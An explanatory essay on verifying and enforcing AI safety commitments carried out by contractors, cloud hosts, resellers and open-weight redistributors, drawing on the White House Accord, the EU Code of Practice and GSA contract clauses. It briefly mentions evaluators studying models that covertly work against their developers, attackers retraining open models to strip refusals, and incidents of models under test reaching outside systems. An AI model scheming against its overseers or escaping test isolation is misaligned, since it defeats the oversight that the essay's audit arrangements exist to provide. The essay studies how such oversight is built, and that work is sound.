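# Verifying AI commitments that contractors, cloud hosts and redistributors carry out

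## How a signatory's promise comes to depend on someone else

AI companies and governments have signed public commitments on how companies will test, secure and supply advanced AI models. The company or state that signs, called the signatory, is responsible for the promise, but other organisations do much of the promised work. Outside laboratories test models, data firms gather the text and images used to train them, and cloud companies run the finished models for paying customers. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, and from then on anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. These third parties have often not signed the commitments themselves. To keep its promise, a signatory needs a way to find out what they did and to act if they did not do what it promised.

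On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge. One clause, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to check that its safety controls operate as intended. OpenAI, for example, cannot do this alone, because a check by its own staff would not be independent. In November it signed agreements with four outside organisations and linked them to its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four is Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, whose *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay at OpenAI from early December, in which Transluce's staff review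 the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Part of OpenAI's promise depends on the skill and care of an outside evaluator's employees. If they do the work badly, the promise fails in substance even if OpenAI did what it could. OpenAI cannot solve this by supervising them closely, because the evaluator is no longer independent if OpenAI steers its conclusions.

### Contractors, hosts and redistributors

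Transluce is in roughly the position of a contractor, a firm that does part of the work by agreement with the signatory (unusually, it takes no payment). A signatory can write into its contract any terms the contractor will accept, such as progress reports, site visits or a right to see records. Ordinarily, it sees the product, such as a test report or a dataset, and little of the work behind it. It can stop payment, cut off access to the model or end the contract. It has less control over any subcontractor the contractor hires, because it has no contract with the subcontractor and may not even know its name.

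A cloud host is a company whose computers run a model and give customers access to it. The developer and host normally have a contract, which both often want to keep. If the developer's own engineers operate the system, the developer can log requests much as it would on its own machines, but if the host's engineers operate it, the developer sees only what they pass on. The developer can withhold new models from the host and, where the contract allows, demand that the host remove old ones, but it relies on the host to remove them.

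Resellers, also called relays or gateways, forward their customers' requests to a model that somebody else runs. To the developer, this traffic can look like one busy customer, and the people behind it stay hidden. A reseller that opened its account with the developer has a contract with it, because the reseller accepted the developer's usage policy, the rules on what customers may use the model for. A reseller that bought its access from a host or another reseller may have no contract with the developer at all. The developer can close an account it knows about, but the reseller can then try to open another.

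Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The only agreement between the developer and a redistributor, who copies, modifies or serves such a model to others, is the licence that came with the download, and a free and open-source licence leaves little room for conditions. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) argues, for example, that developers could not ban copyright-infringing uses in such a licence. The developer can see public copies and perhaps download counts, but not what people do on their own machines, and it can stop almost nothing they do with the model. OpenAI acknowledged in the safety documentation for its open models that determined attackers could retrain a released model to bypass its refusals, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access.

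### Finding out, and making it happen

Verification and enforcement need separate treatment because a signatory may be able to do one but not the other. Verification means finding out whether the third party did the promised act, and enforcement means making it perform or penalizing it if it doesn't. OpenAI might learn within a day that somebody has published a version of its open model with the refusals trained out, but have no way to withdraw it. With a contractor, the signatory often has ample remedies in its contract but doesn't know it has grounds to use them.

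How hard a commitment is to verify depends a good deal on whether the signatory promised an outcome (a duty of result) or reasonable steps towards one (a duty of effort). One clause of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for model developers published in July 2025, changed from a duty of effort to a duty of result during drafting. The clause covers web-crawlers, the programs that collect training data from websites. In the March 2025 version, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), signatories would "make reasonable efforts to exclude" known piracy sites from their crawling, whereas in the final text they commit to exclude them. The law firm Slaughter and May counts this among several commitments that were raised from "best" or "reasonable" efforts to absolute ones.

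Under the absolute wording, an inspector could compare a crawler's log with the list of excluded sites, and a single match on a site listed at the time would show a breach. Under the earlier wording, the same match proves little, and the inspector has to ask what steps the company took and what a reasonable company would have done. The wording also decides who carries the risk of a third party's failure. A signatory with a duty of result is in breach when its contractor fails, however carefully it chose the contractor, while a signatory with a duty of effort can reply that it picked a reputable firm and asked sensible questions. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the effort wording for anything they do not control.

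Economists study such relationships as the principal-agent problem. A principal (here the signatory) relies on an agent (the third party) whose interests differ from its own and who knows things it does not. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe once the agreement is in force. For example, a testing firm might run half the agreed tests but report running them all. Hidden information is something the agent knows and the principal does not, often before they sign. A data supplier knows whether its crawler ignored the instructions on the websites it visited, but the buyer cannot tell from the files.

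The natural remedy for hidden action is inspection, and for hidden information it is questions and warranties before signing. Paying by results, which economists would also suggest, works poorly for safety testing because a careful test of a safe model and a careless test of a dangerous one can both end in a report that the tester found nothing.

### When a breach pays

Suppose that the third party weighs costs against benefits. Let *G* be what it gains by breaking the promise, *p* the chance of detection, and *F* the penalty that follows detection. A breach pays when

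*G* > *p* × *F*

and the promise is worth keeping when the inequality runs the other way.

All the figures in the following examples are invented. A testing firm agrees to run a model inside a network cut off from the internet. Having an engineer confirm the isolation before every run costs $60,000 over the job, which the firm saves if it skips the checks. The signatory's inspections have a 10% chance of revealing the omission, in which case the contract lets the signatory reclaim $300,000. The expected penalty is 0.10 × $300,000 = $30,000, so the firm comes out $30,000 ahead by cheating. The break-even chance of detection is $60,000 / $300,000, or 20%, so the signatory would have to more than double its rate of detection to deter the firm. It could instead raise the penalty above $600,000, but a small firm may not have that much money, and a penalty the signatory can't collect won't deter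 it. The prospect of losing future business may deter the firm at less cost to the signatory. If the firm also expects that being caught would lose it $400,000 in profit on later contracts, its total loss if caught, *F*, rises to $700,000 and the expected penalty to $70,000, which is enough to deter it without more inspections.

The calculation is different for a reseller that earns, say, $200,000 a year from customers whom the developer's usage policy excludes. The developer has no contract with the reseller and can only close its account, which would cost the reseller $20,000 in disruption. Even if detection were certain, the reseller would gain ten times what it lost, so better monitoring alone would not deter it. Someone who republishes open weights anonymously faces a penalty close to zero, so almost any gain makes a breach worthwhile.

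In the formula, *p* is the chance that the signatory notices a breach, proves it and collects the penalty. If it has a 50% chance of noticing, a 50% chance of proving what it noticed and an 80% chance of then collecting, *p* is 20%. The formula also assumes that a firm chooses to breach, but many failures are mistakes. ITPro traced incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular. A firm does not weigh up the gain from an error it has not noticed, so a penalty can only change how much it spends beforehand on avoiding errors.

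### The White House Accord

The White House Accord is the most prominent recent AI commitment in the United States. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Donald Trump signed it alongside Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

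The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
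3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The outside auditor is the only third party in the four layers. They contain nothing about firms that test models under contract, cloud hosts, resellers or people who redistribute weights. The first layer arguably reaches them indirectly, since it concerns a company's models and a model is still the company's when it runs on someone else's computers. This matters because three of the signatories had already disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, as Mascellino notes. But in the wording that The Western Journal reproduced, the companies promise only to implement "robust internal controls"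 to keep models from hacking. This looks closer to a duty of effort than to a duty of result, so a company whose controls were robust and failed anyway could claim to have kept its word.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord, Hindustan Times reported. Their companies are among the most relevant third parties because Microsoft's cloud serves OpenAI's models and Amazon's serves Anthropic's. A good part of these models' commercial use therefore runs through a host that has not signed, even though the developer has. Google, which both develops models and runs a cloud, did sign.

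The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". The text attaches no penalty to a breach, so *F* in the deterrence condition consists of whatever embarrassment, lost business or later legislation a company expects to follow. Detection is also uncertain. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two signatories could give their auditors quite different access and both claim to comply.

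### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI's agreements are an early indication of what the third layer involves in practice. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. The change in November 2026 was that evaluators would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for this arrangement. Tests on a finished model, shortly before release, come too late for dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which a test of the model alone does not reveal.

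OpenAI signed with the four organisations on 16 November, by the account of Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out. They will look for such behaviour in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's internal use of its models.
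- METR, a nonprofit evaluator, will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward).
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will study them during training. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- Transluce will review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

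Transluce published its terms in unusual detail, and they give OpenAI considerable control. OpenAI must approve individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides on any request for further access. It sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce keeps editorial control and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted findings.

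Critics compared these arrangements with a promise from September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, and noted that OpenAI admits METR's assessment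 is narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The criticism is fair for Altman's promise but less so for the Accord, which sets no minimum level of access. Mowshowitz likewise finds it plausible that OpenAI is living up to the Accord but clear that it has not kept Altman's promise. The agreements also differ from the usual principal-agent relationship, in which the agent has the hidden information. Here OpenAI, the principal, relies on the evaluators to carry out its promise but holds the hidden information itself, and the public, which the audit is meant to reassure, has no contract with either side. For outsiders, the most useful term may be the evaluators' right to report on the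 terms themselves. Apollo has secured a similar right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Code is longer and more exact. It is also voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which has its own rules for suppliers and for those who modify a model. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories as of April 2026. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta and Nvidia were not on the list. Amazon and Microsoft are therefore bound by the Code but not by the Accord. However, the commitments are for providers of general-purpose AI models, so the two companies signed for the models they put on the market themselves, not for every model they host.

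*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text, three parts of which bear on third parties. One is the set of commitments on web-crawlers in the copyright chapter, which apply where signatories use crawlers themselves "or have such web-crawlers used on their behalf", so a company cannot escape them by hiring someone else to do the crawling. The phrase seems wide enough to cover a subcontractor too. Signatories may not bypass paywalls, must exclude the listed piracy sites, and must use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages they may fetch. But the text gives no method for checking what a hired crawler did. The drafters also qualified the purpose of these measures, changing the opening words from "In order to ensure" in the third draft to "In order to help ensure" in the final version.

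The security commitments come closer to a means of verification. Signatories must keep a secure register of every device and location that stores a model's unreleased weights, which on a plain reading includes machines in a cloud host's data centre. They must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to those weights. Where appropriate, they must also run the model on hardware that can prove to a remote party which software it is running. A signatory may replace any of these measures with one that achieves the same objective. The duties lapse once the weights are public, and they never apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, so redistributors fall outside them. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025) anticipated this difficulty in the opening principles of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code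 of Practice*, where they wrote that commitments might need adapting for developers who release weights freely, because those developers have different tools for managing risk.

The Code is much more specific than the Accord about outside evaluators. It counts an evaluator as independent only if the evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Transluce's refusal of payment fits this definition well. It is less clear whether OpenAI's power to approve staff and restrict publication does, although the Code itself expects signatories to give evaluators access and other resources. Zacherl's text gives 20 business days as an adequate period for most evaluations, and Transluce's six weeks exceed that. When evaluators examine models already on the market, the signatory's disclosure procedure may not delay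 publication by more than 30 business days unless the circumstances are exceptional.

The requirement for outside evaluation still has gaps. A signatory can go without an outside evaluator if it searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then account for the added uncertainty when judging the model's risks. A signatory may also rely on the evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, so the evaluator's actual staffing can remain hidden.

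Developers also train on datasets that other firms have already collected, and the drafters removed a passage about these datasets. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the second draft called for copyright due diligence on them, while the third called only for reasonable efforts to obtain information. Under Measure I.2.4 of the third draft, a signatory would try to learn whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the supplier's website or by asking. Peukert and Castets-Renard added that the measure did "not imply a commitment to verify".

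CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, objected that replacing "assurances" with a glance at a supplier's website removed any meaningful diligence. The objection was reasonable because a supplier that ignored robots.txt has little reason to admit it there.

The final text has no such measure. COMMUNIA reports that the chair spoke of dropping it after criticism from all categories of stakeholders, and Slaughter and May conclude that no commitment on the subject remains. The final text expressly preserves the application of copyright law to scraped material that a signatory obtains from others. But the Code makes a developer responsible for the behavior of a crawler it commissions, while a developer that buys the same pages from an independent supplier does not have to ask how they were scraped.

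## The case for passing the obligation down by contract

The Code of Practice lets a developer buy scraped web pages without asking how the supplier collected them, but the developer can still address this in the purchase contract. The contract can require the supplier to have followed robots.txt when crawling, to keep its crawl logs and provide them on request, and to refund the developer if the logs show a breach. Supporters of passing obligations down by contract want signatories to include similar terms in their contracts with every firm on which a commitment depends.

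Supporters of passing the obligation down by contract argue that the contractor consents to it, having had the chance to read it, price it and refuse it. A testing firm that knows it cannot fully cut its network off from the internet has a reason to say so, or to ask for more money, when a contract requires isolation. Negotiation therefore reveals some of this hidden information before anyone relies on the firm's promise. The firm also knows its own machines, staff and suppliers, so it can usually find a cheaper way to meet the duty than a signatory or a regulator could prescribe.

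Contracts are also quick to write and can be very exact. Two companies can settle terms for a particular model within weeks, across national borders, and revise them when the next model arrives. If the other firm breaches the agreement, the signatory can withhold payment, sue for its losses or hire somebody else. A breach is worthwhile only while the gain, *G*, exceeds the chance of detection, *p*, multiplied by the penalty, *F*. A contract can raise both *p* and *F* with the consent of the firm it is meant to deter. Contracts work even for independent evaluators, up to a point. They can fix how many tests an evaluator runs and which records it keeps while leaving the conclusions entirely to the evaluator.

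### What each clause does

A flow-down clause obliges the contractor to put the same duty into its contracts with subcontractors, who must do the same in theirs. Without one, a testing firm that promised an isolated network could rent servers from a company that had made no such promise. The testing firm would still answer to the signatory if the isolation failed, but the company running the servers would have no duty to maintain it.

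Prior approval lets the signatory refuse a subcontractor before the work starts. It also gives the signatory a list of subcontractors, which it needs to check anybody further down the chain. Approval can also limit the length of the chain, since a signatory may accept one layer of subcontractors and refuse a second.

Audit and inspection rights let the signatory look at the work itself. Their value depends largely on how much warning the contractor gets, who pays, and whether the right extends to a subcontractor's premises. A firm that receives a month's notice has time to fix or hide problems. Audits also depend on record-keeping, because an inspector who arrives in June can only learn about a test run in March if somebody logged it. Records also make a breach easier to prove. If the contract requires a log of every run, a missing log is itself a breach, and the signatory does not have to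 show what happened during the run.

An incident-notice clause requires the contractor to report its own failures. The contractor has reason to comply, because concealment would be a second breach, often with worse consequences than the first, and many incidents are discovered anyway. The clause probably works best for honest mistakes, such as the misconfigurations at the testing firm Irregular, where the contractor gained nothing from the failure itself.

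Under an indemnity, the contractor reimburses the signatory for specified losses, such as a claim by someone whose computer system the tested model entered. The indemnity is worth only as much as the contractor's assets and insurance can cover. Reimbursement also does not fulfil the signatory's original commitment, so if the public was promised a careful safety test, it still does not have one.

Suspension and termination are the quickest remedies. Suspension halts the work or cuts off access to the model while the facts are still unclear, so a sensible contract allows it on reasonable suspicion and reserves termination for proven breaches. The threat of either is credible if the signatory can do without the contractor. A developer whose largest host handles half its sales will hesitate to suspend that host over a late report.

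### People who are not party to the contract

The main legal obstacle is privity, the rule that a contract creates rights and duties only for those who made it. The rule defeated a flow-down in the 1915 English case *Dunlop v Selfridge*. Dunlop sold tyres to a wholesaler, Dew, on terms that forbade sales below Dunlop's list price and required Dew to obtain the same promise from traders who bought from it. Dew obtained the promise from the department store Selfridge, which also agreed to pay Dunlop £5 for every tyre it sold below that price. Selfridge undercut the price and Dunlop sued, but the House of Lords dismissed the claim because Selfridge had made its promise to Dew, which left Dunlop with no contract on which to sue.

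A signatory with a subcontractor two steps away is in Dunlop's position. It can claim against its own contractor, which can claim against the subcontractor. This fails if a firm in the middle goes bankrupt or prefers not to sue a supplier it needs.

A contractor and subcontractor can include a third-party-beneficiary clause in their agreement, which lets the signatory enforce certain terms even though it is not a party. English law has allowed this since the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, provided that the contract identifies the third party by name, class or description. American courts generally allow it where the parties intended the third party to benefit. The European Commission's standard clauses for data processing contain a narrow version, which lets the customer end the subcontract and order the subcontractor to erase or return the data if the contractor has disappeared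 or become insolvent.

Commercial contracts often state that only the parties may enforce them, so the signatory has to require its contractor to include the beneficiary clause among the terms it passes down. The clause gives the signatory rights only against businesses that have agreed to those terms. A reseller using a stolen account, for example, has agreed to nothing and so owes no contractual duty.

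A contract could also let people outside the industry enforce its terms. The Commission's clauses for sending personal data abroad let the people whose data is sent enforce many of the terms against the companies that signed. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could in principle give a public body a similar right, although companies have little reason to offer one voluntarily.

### The model in European data protection law

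The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the most developed system of flow-down duties. Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a firm that handles the data for it. A processor may hire sub-processors, which may hire others. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of proper handling, and a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before hiring a sub-processor. Under Article 28(4), the processor must impose the same data protection duties on each sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the controller if a sub-processor fails to meet them.

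Making the first processor liable for its suppliers' failures gives the controller one firm to sue, however far down the chain the failure occurred. It also gives the processor a reason to choose its suppliers well. But the controller remains responsible to regulators and to the people whose data it holds.

Denmark's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, how far down the chain a controller must look. The first part of the EDPB's answer, in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), is that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, along with a description of what each one does. This applies however low the risk. The processor should supply this information unprompted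 and keep it current. One reason is that if a firm in the middle becomes insolvent or stops answering, the controller has to know whom to contact next.

The controller also makes the final decision on each sub-processor. It can authorise them one at a time, in which case the processor must treat silence as a refusal. Or it can give a general authorisation that sets criteria for the processor's choice and gives the controller enough time to object to changes.

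A controller must verify the guarantees at every level of risk, but the depth of the checks varies. It might send a questionnaire, read policies and certificates, rely on a trustworthy outside audit, or visit the site. It may use its processor's information about the sub-processors, but it should ask for more if that information looks incomplete or wrong, and check more thoroughly where the processing puts people at high risk. It should repeat the checks at suitable intervals, and it bears the burden of proving that it took proper care.

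The EDPB said controllers should decide case by case whether to ask for a contract in the chain, and need not collect every one. They should ask if, for example, a sub-processor suffers a data breach. They should also have a process for auditing a sample of the contracts to check that the duties were passed down. The wording may differ from tier to tier as long as the duties are the same in substance. Even if every contract is in order, the clauses "cannot - by themselves - demonstrate" that anybody carries out the guarantees.

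The law firm HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* describes the result as a significant additional burden on controllers, which seems right, particularly for small organisations with long supply chains. Still, the scheme suits AI commitments fairly well. A developer that hires a testing firm could keep a full list of the companies involved, check a sample of the subcontracts, and reserve site visits for tests of dangerous capabilities.

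However, the GDPR is only partly an example of what contracts can do, because the regulation itself requires the clauses and places duties directly on processors, which regulators can fine. A processor therefore can't refuse an audit clause without failing to comply with the law, whereas a contractor is free to negotiate over the same clause in an agreement about a voluntary AI commitment.

### Usage policies and the terms behind them

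AI developers already pass duties to their customers in this way. Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage policies that forbid, among other things, help with weapons and the sexual exploitation of children, and their standard business terms make the policy part of the contract. A company that builds a chatbot on one of these models has to answer to the developer for how its own users behave. It therefore has good reason to copy the main prohibitions into its own terms of service. The developers also restrict resale. (For one kind of duty, the labelling of AI-generated content, California requires large providers to bind their licensees by contract.)

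Customers who reach a model through a cloud host can have a contract with the developer or only with the host. Customers who use Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud accept terms with both Anthropic and Amazon, so Anthropic keeps a direct claim against businesses it may never otherwise deal with. Microsoft's cloud customers who use OpenAI's models have ordinarily contracted with Microsoft, under Microsoft's own code of conduct. If one of them breaks the rules, OpenAI depends on Microsoft to act. The first arrangement is clearly better for a developer worried about privity, though the developer still has to learn of the breach.

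The public can read the rules for a small business that rents access to a model, but usually not the rules for the company that hosts it, because developers and hosts keep most of the text of their agreements confidential. The companies mainly announce investment, purchases of computing power and exclusive rights. They rarely disclose whether a host must report misuse, admit the developer's auditors or delete a withdrawn model by a certain date. Transluce's published terms with OpenAI are a rare exception among private agreements in the industry.

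### The American federal clause

A usage policy places duties on an AI developer's customers, but the United States government has now used its purchasing power as a customer to place duties on developers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has written a contract clause for large language models. Its direct contracts are often with prime contractors, which build products on other companies' models.

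The first draft of the clause, in March 2026, made the prime contractor responsible for "service providers". Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026) quotes the definition, which included any entity that supplies or licenses an AI system "but is not a party to the contract". The contractor would thus have been responsible for companies that had not accepted any obligations themselves. In the June draft, GSA divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote separate duties for each. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties had to pass through the entire chain, including firms outside the prime contract.

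GSA issued the final text on 28 September, and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. It is a class deviation, a policy that departs from the agency's standing procurement rules. A formal rulemaking with public comment is still to come.

The final clause applies when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the four fixed roles no longer determine who must accept the duties. A contractor must now pass those duties to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the model, to the extent that it handles government data. According to FedScoop's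 *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

The obligation therefore covers a developer whose own servers process an agency's questions, but it seems not to cover one whose downloadable weights run on the contractor's machines, because that developer never receives the data. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, had asked for a change on this point. Its comments on the June draft, summarised in PSC (2026), called the flow-down to open-weight developers unworkable. Contractors need not pass on the rules about foreign origin and control for fully open models, whose code and training data are also public, but FedScoop reports that models with only their weights published get no such exemption. It is hard to see whom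 a contractor would ask to sign those terms after downloading a file.

The government has kept strong remedies. It may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours of learning of it. The clause also overrides any conflicting commercial terms.

Under the rule of privity, though, that override works only between the government and firms that have accepted the clause. A developer's standard terms may allow it to replace a model at short notice. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) reports that the contractor must give the government 30 days' written warning before a material change such as a replacement, and notes that contractors may depend on the provider for such information. Unless the developer has accepted a matching duty, the contractor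 must warn the government but has no right to be warned by the developer. GSA has eased the problem for model retirements by giving the contractor five business days from the provider's notice to warn the government.

On paper at least, GSA requires less verification than the EDPB. A contractor must use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its subcontractors. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists the evidence the contractor must produce: the flow-down clauses, attestations from subcontractors, and a record of its own inquiries. In the first two, a firm promises or declares that it complies. The EDPB also lets controllers rely on information from their processors, but only if that information demonstrates compliance.

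### A promise that fails on timing

Some duties, such as a ban on training with a customer's data, can pass down a chain of contracts word for word because they mean the same thing at every level. Deadlines do not work this way, because the time allowed at each level adds up.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a signatory has promised to report any serious incident to a public authority within 15 days of its discovery by anyone involved in the work. It hires a testing firm, which rents a testing platform from a software company, which rents servers from a data-centre operator. Each of the three contracts gives the supplier seven days to notify its customer. On day 0 the data-centre operator discovers that a model under test has reached an outside system. It tells the software company on day 7, the software company tells the testing firm on day 14, and the testing firm tells the signatory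 on day 21. Every supplier has met its contractual deadline, but the report is already six days late.

The signatory also needs time to check the facts and write the report, say five days. If the deadlines for the three tiers are *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, the promise holds only when

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ + 5 ≤ 15

which leaves ten days for all three tiers together. The table compares some ways of dividing them.

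| Notice terms | Signatory hears by | Report ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days at each of three tiers | Day 21 | Day 26 |
| Three days at each of three tiers | Day 9 | Day 14 |
| Three days at each of four tiers | Day 12 | Day 17 |
| Every tier notifies the signatory directly within five days | Day 5 | Day 10 |

A three-day limit at each tier would make the promise achievable, with a day to spare. The promise would fail again if the data-centre operator brought in its own subcontractor, which is a good reason to require approval for each new tier. It would also fail if the limits were counted in business days, because three business days can take five calendar days over a weekend.

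With direct notice, each supplier tells the signatory and its own customer at the same time. This is safer because the timing does not depend on the length of the chain. To enforce it, the signatory needs a beneficiary clause in every subcontract or a short separate agreement with each supplier. Suppliers may resist, because direct notice reveals their mistakes to their customer's customer.

The starting point matters as much as the number of days. If the signatory had promised to report within 15 days of its own discovery, the first arrangement in the table would comply, and the authority might hear of the incident on day 36. The GDPR similarly gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it, and European regulators generally consider the controller aware once its processor has told it. The processor must do so "without undue delay", but this sets no fixed number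 of days, so the total time allowed can't be calculated. Notice periods also don't help if nobody in the chain has noticed the incident.

### Where contracts run short

Many of the duties that companies pass down are vague. Contracts require "appropriate controls", and the GDPR requires "appropriate" measures. Each firm in the chain will tend to interpret such words to fit what it already does, and the signatory may find out only in court whether that interpretation was right. The danger is greatest when the signatory has a duty of result and its contractors have only a duty of effort, since a contractor can then try hard, fail and owe nothing. A more exact clause, such as one requiring an engineer to confirm the network isolation before every run and sign a log, is far easier to check. But it may miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and a contractor can comply with it fully without thinking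 much about safety.

Companies also leave their audit rights unused. Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law new EDPB guidelines and opinions* describes it as common practice to sign a data processing agreement and then consider the matter closed, which the EDPB has rejected. Likely reasons are that audits cost money, can sour a useful relationship, and may reveal problems that the signatory would then have to address. If an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a skipped safety check but the signatory audits only one job in ten, the chance of detection is 5%, however broad its contractual right to inspect.

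A signatory can obtain only the terms that the other side will accept. Few companies develop the most capable models or run clouds large enough to serve them, so a small customer usually gets their standard terms. Even the federal government made concessions. After criticism from industry, GSA dropped its outright ban on foreign AI components, narrowed the flow-down and replaced detailed rules on political neutrality with a duty of "reasonable efforts". It did keep its override of commercial terms, which few private buyers could have obtained. A large developer has the opposite problem with a small testing firm, which may sign almost anything to win the work, including an indemnity far larger than it could pay.

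## The case for keeping control of the running system

A contract makes the signatory depend on another firm to do the promised act, report its own failures and accept the consequences. Supporters of keeping control want to reduce that dependence, and argue that a company should make promises only about systems it can monitor and switch off itself. For example, a developer that promises to keep its model out of cyberattacks should see the requests that reach the model, or at least run the software that screens them. It should also be able to refuse a request or close an account without anyone else's permission.

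A developer can keep control of the running system by hosting the model itself, on computers its own engineers operate. It can also let a cloud host run the machines, provided the developer installs its own safeguards on them, such as misuse classifiers, programs that score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. A contract works through detection and penalties, but a classifier that blocks a forbidden request removes the gain, *G*, because the customer never gets the answer. It therefore works even against customers who have nothing to lose or who opened their account under a false name.

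This kind of control is expensive, since the developer has to build or rent enough computing power for all its customers, or persuade a host to allow its software. The developer also checks itself, so the public has to trust its account of what the classifiers found.

### How a cloud host serves a closed model

A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. To sell it through a cloud, the developer typically gives the host a copy of the weights and the software that runs them. The host loads both onto its servers behind an endpoint, the network address where customers send requests. The host can process each prompt without sending it outside its own network. It checks the customer's account, may screen the prompt, runs the model, may screen the answer, and returns it. The host then bills the customer and pays the developer its share.

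| | Developer runs the service | Host runs the service | Developer's safeguards on the host's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | Developer | Host, under licence | Host, under licence |
| Who can see prompts and logs | Developer | Host | Host, and the developer if its software may send data back |
| Who runs misuse classifiers | Developer | Host | Developer |
| Who can cut off a customer | Developer | Host, perhaps at the developer's request | Host, though the developer's software may block requests |

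Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock, its service for hosted models, described the middle arrangement. Amazon copied each developer's software into accounts that only Amazon staff operated and the developer could not enter, so the developer saw no prompts, answers or logs. Microsoft told Azure customers using OpenAI's models that OpenAI would not receive their prompts and that Microsoft would look for abuse itself. But when Microsoft added Anthropic's model Claude to its Foundry service in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model on its own infrastructure while Microsoft handled access and billing.

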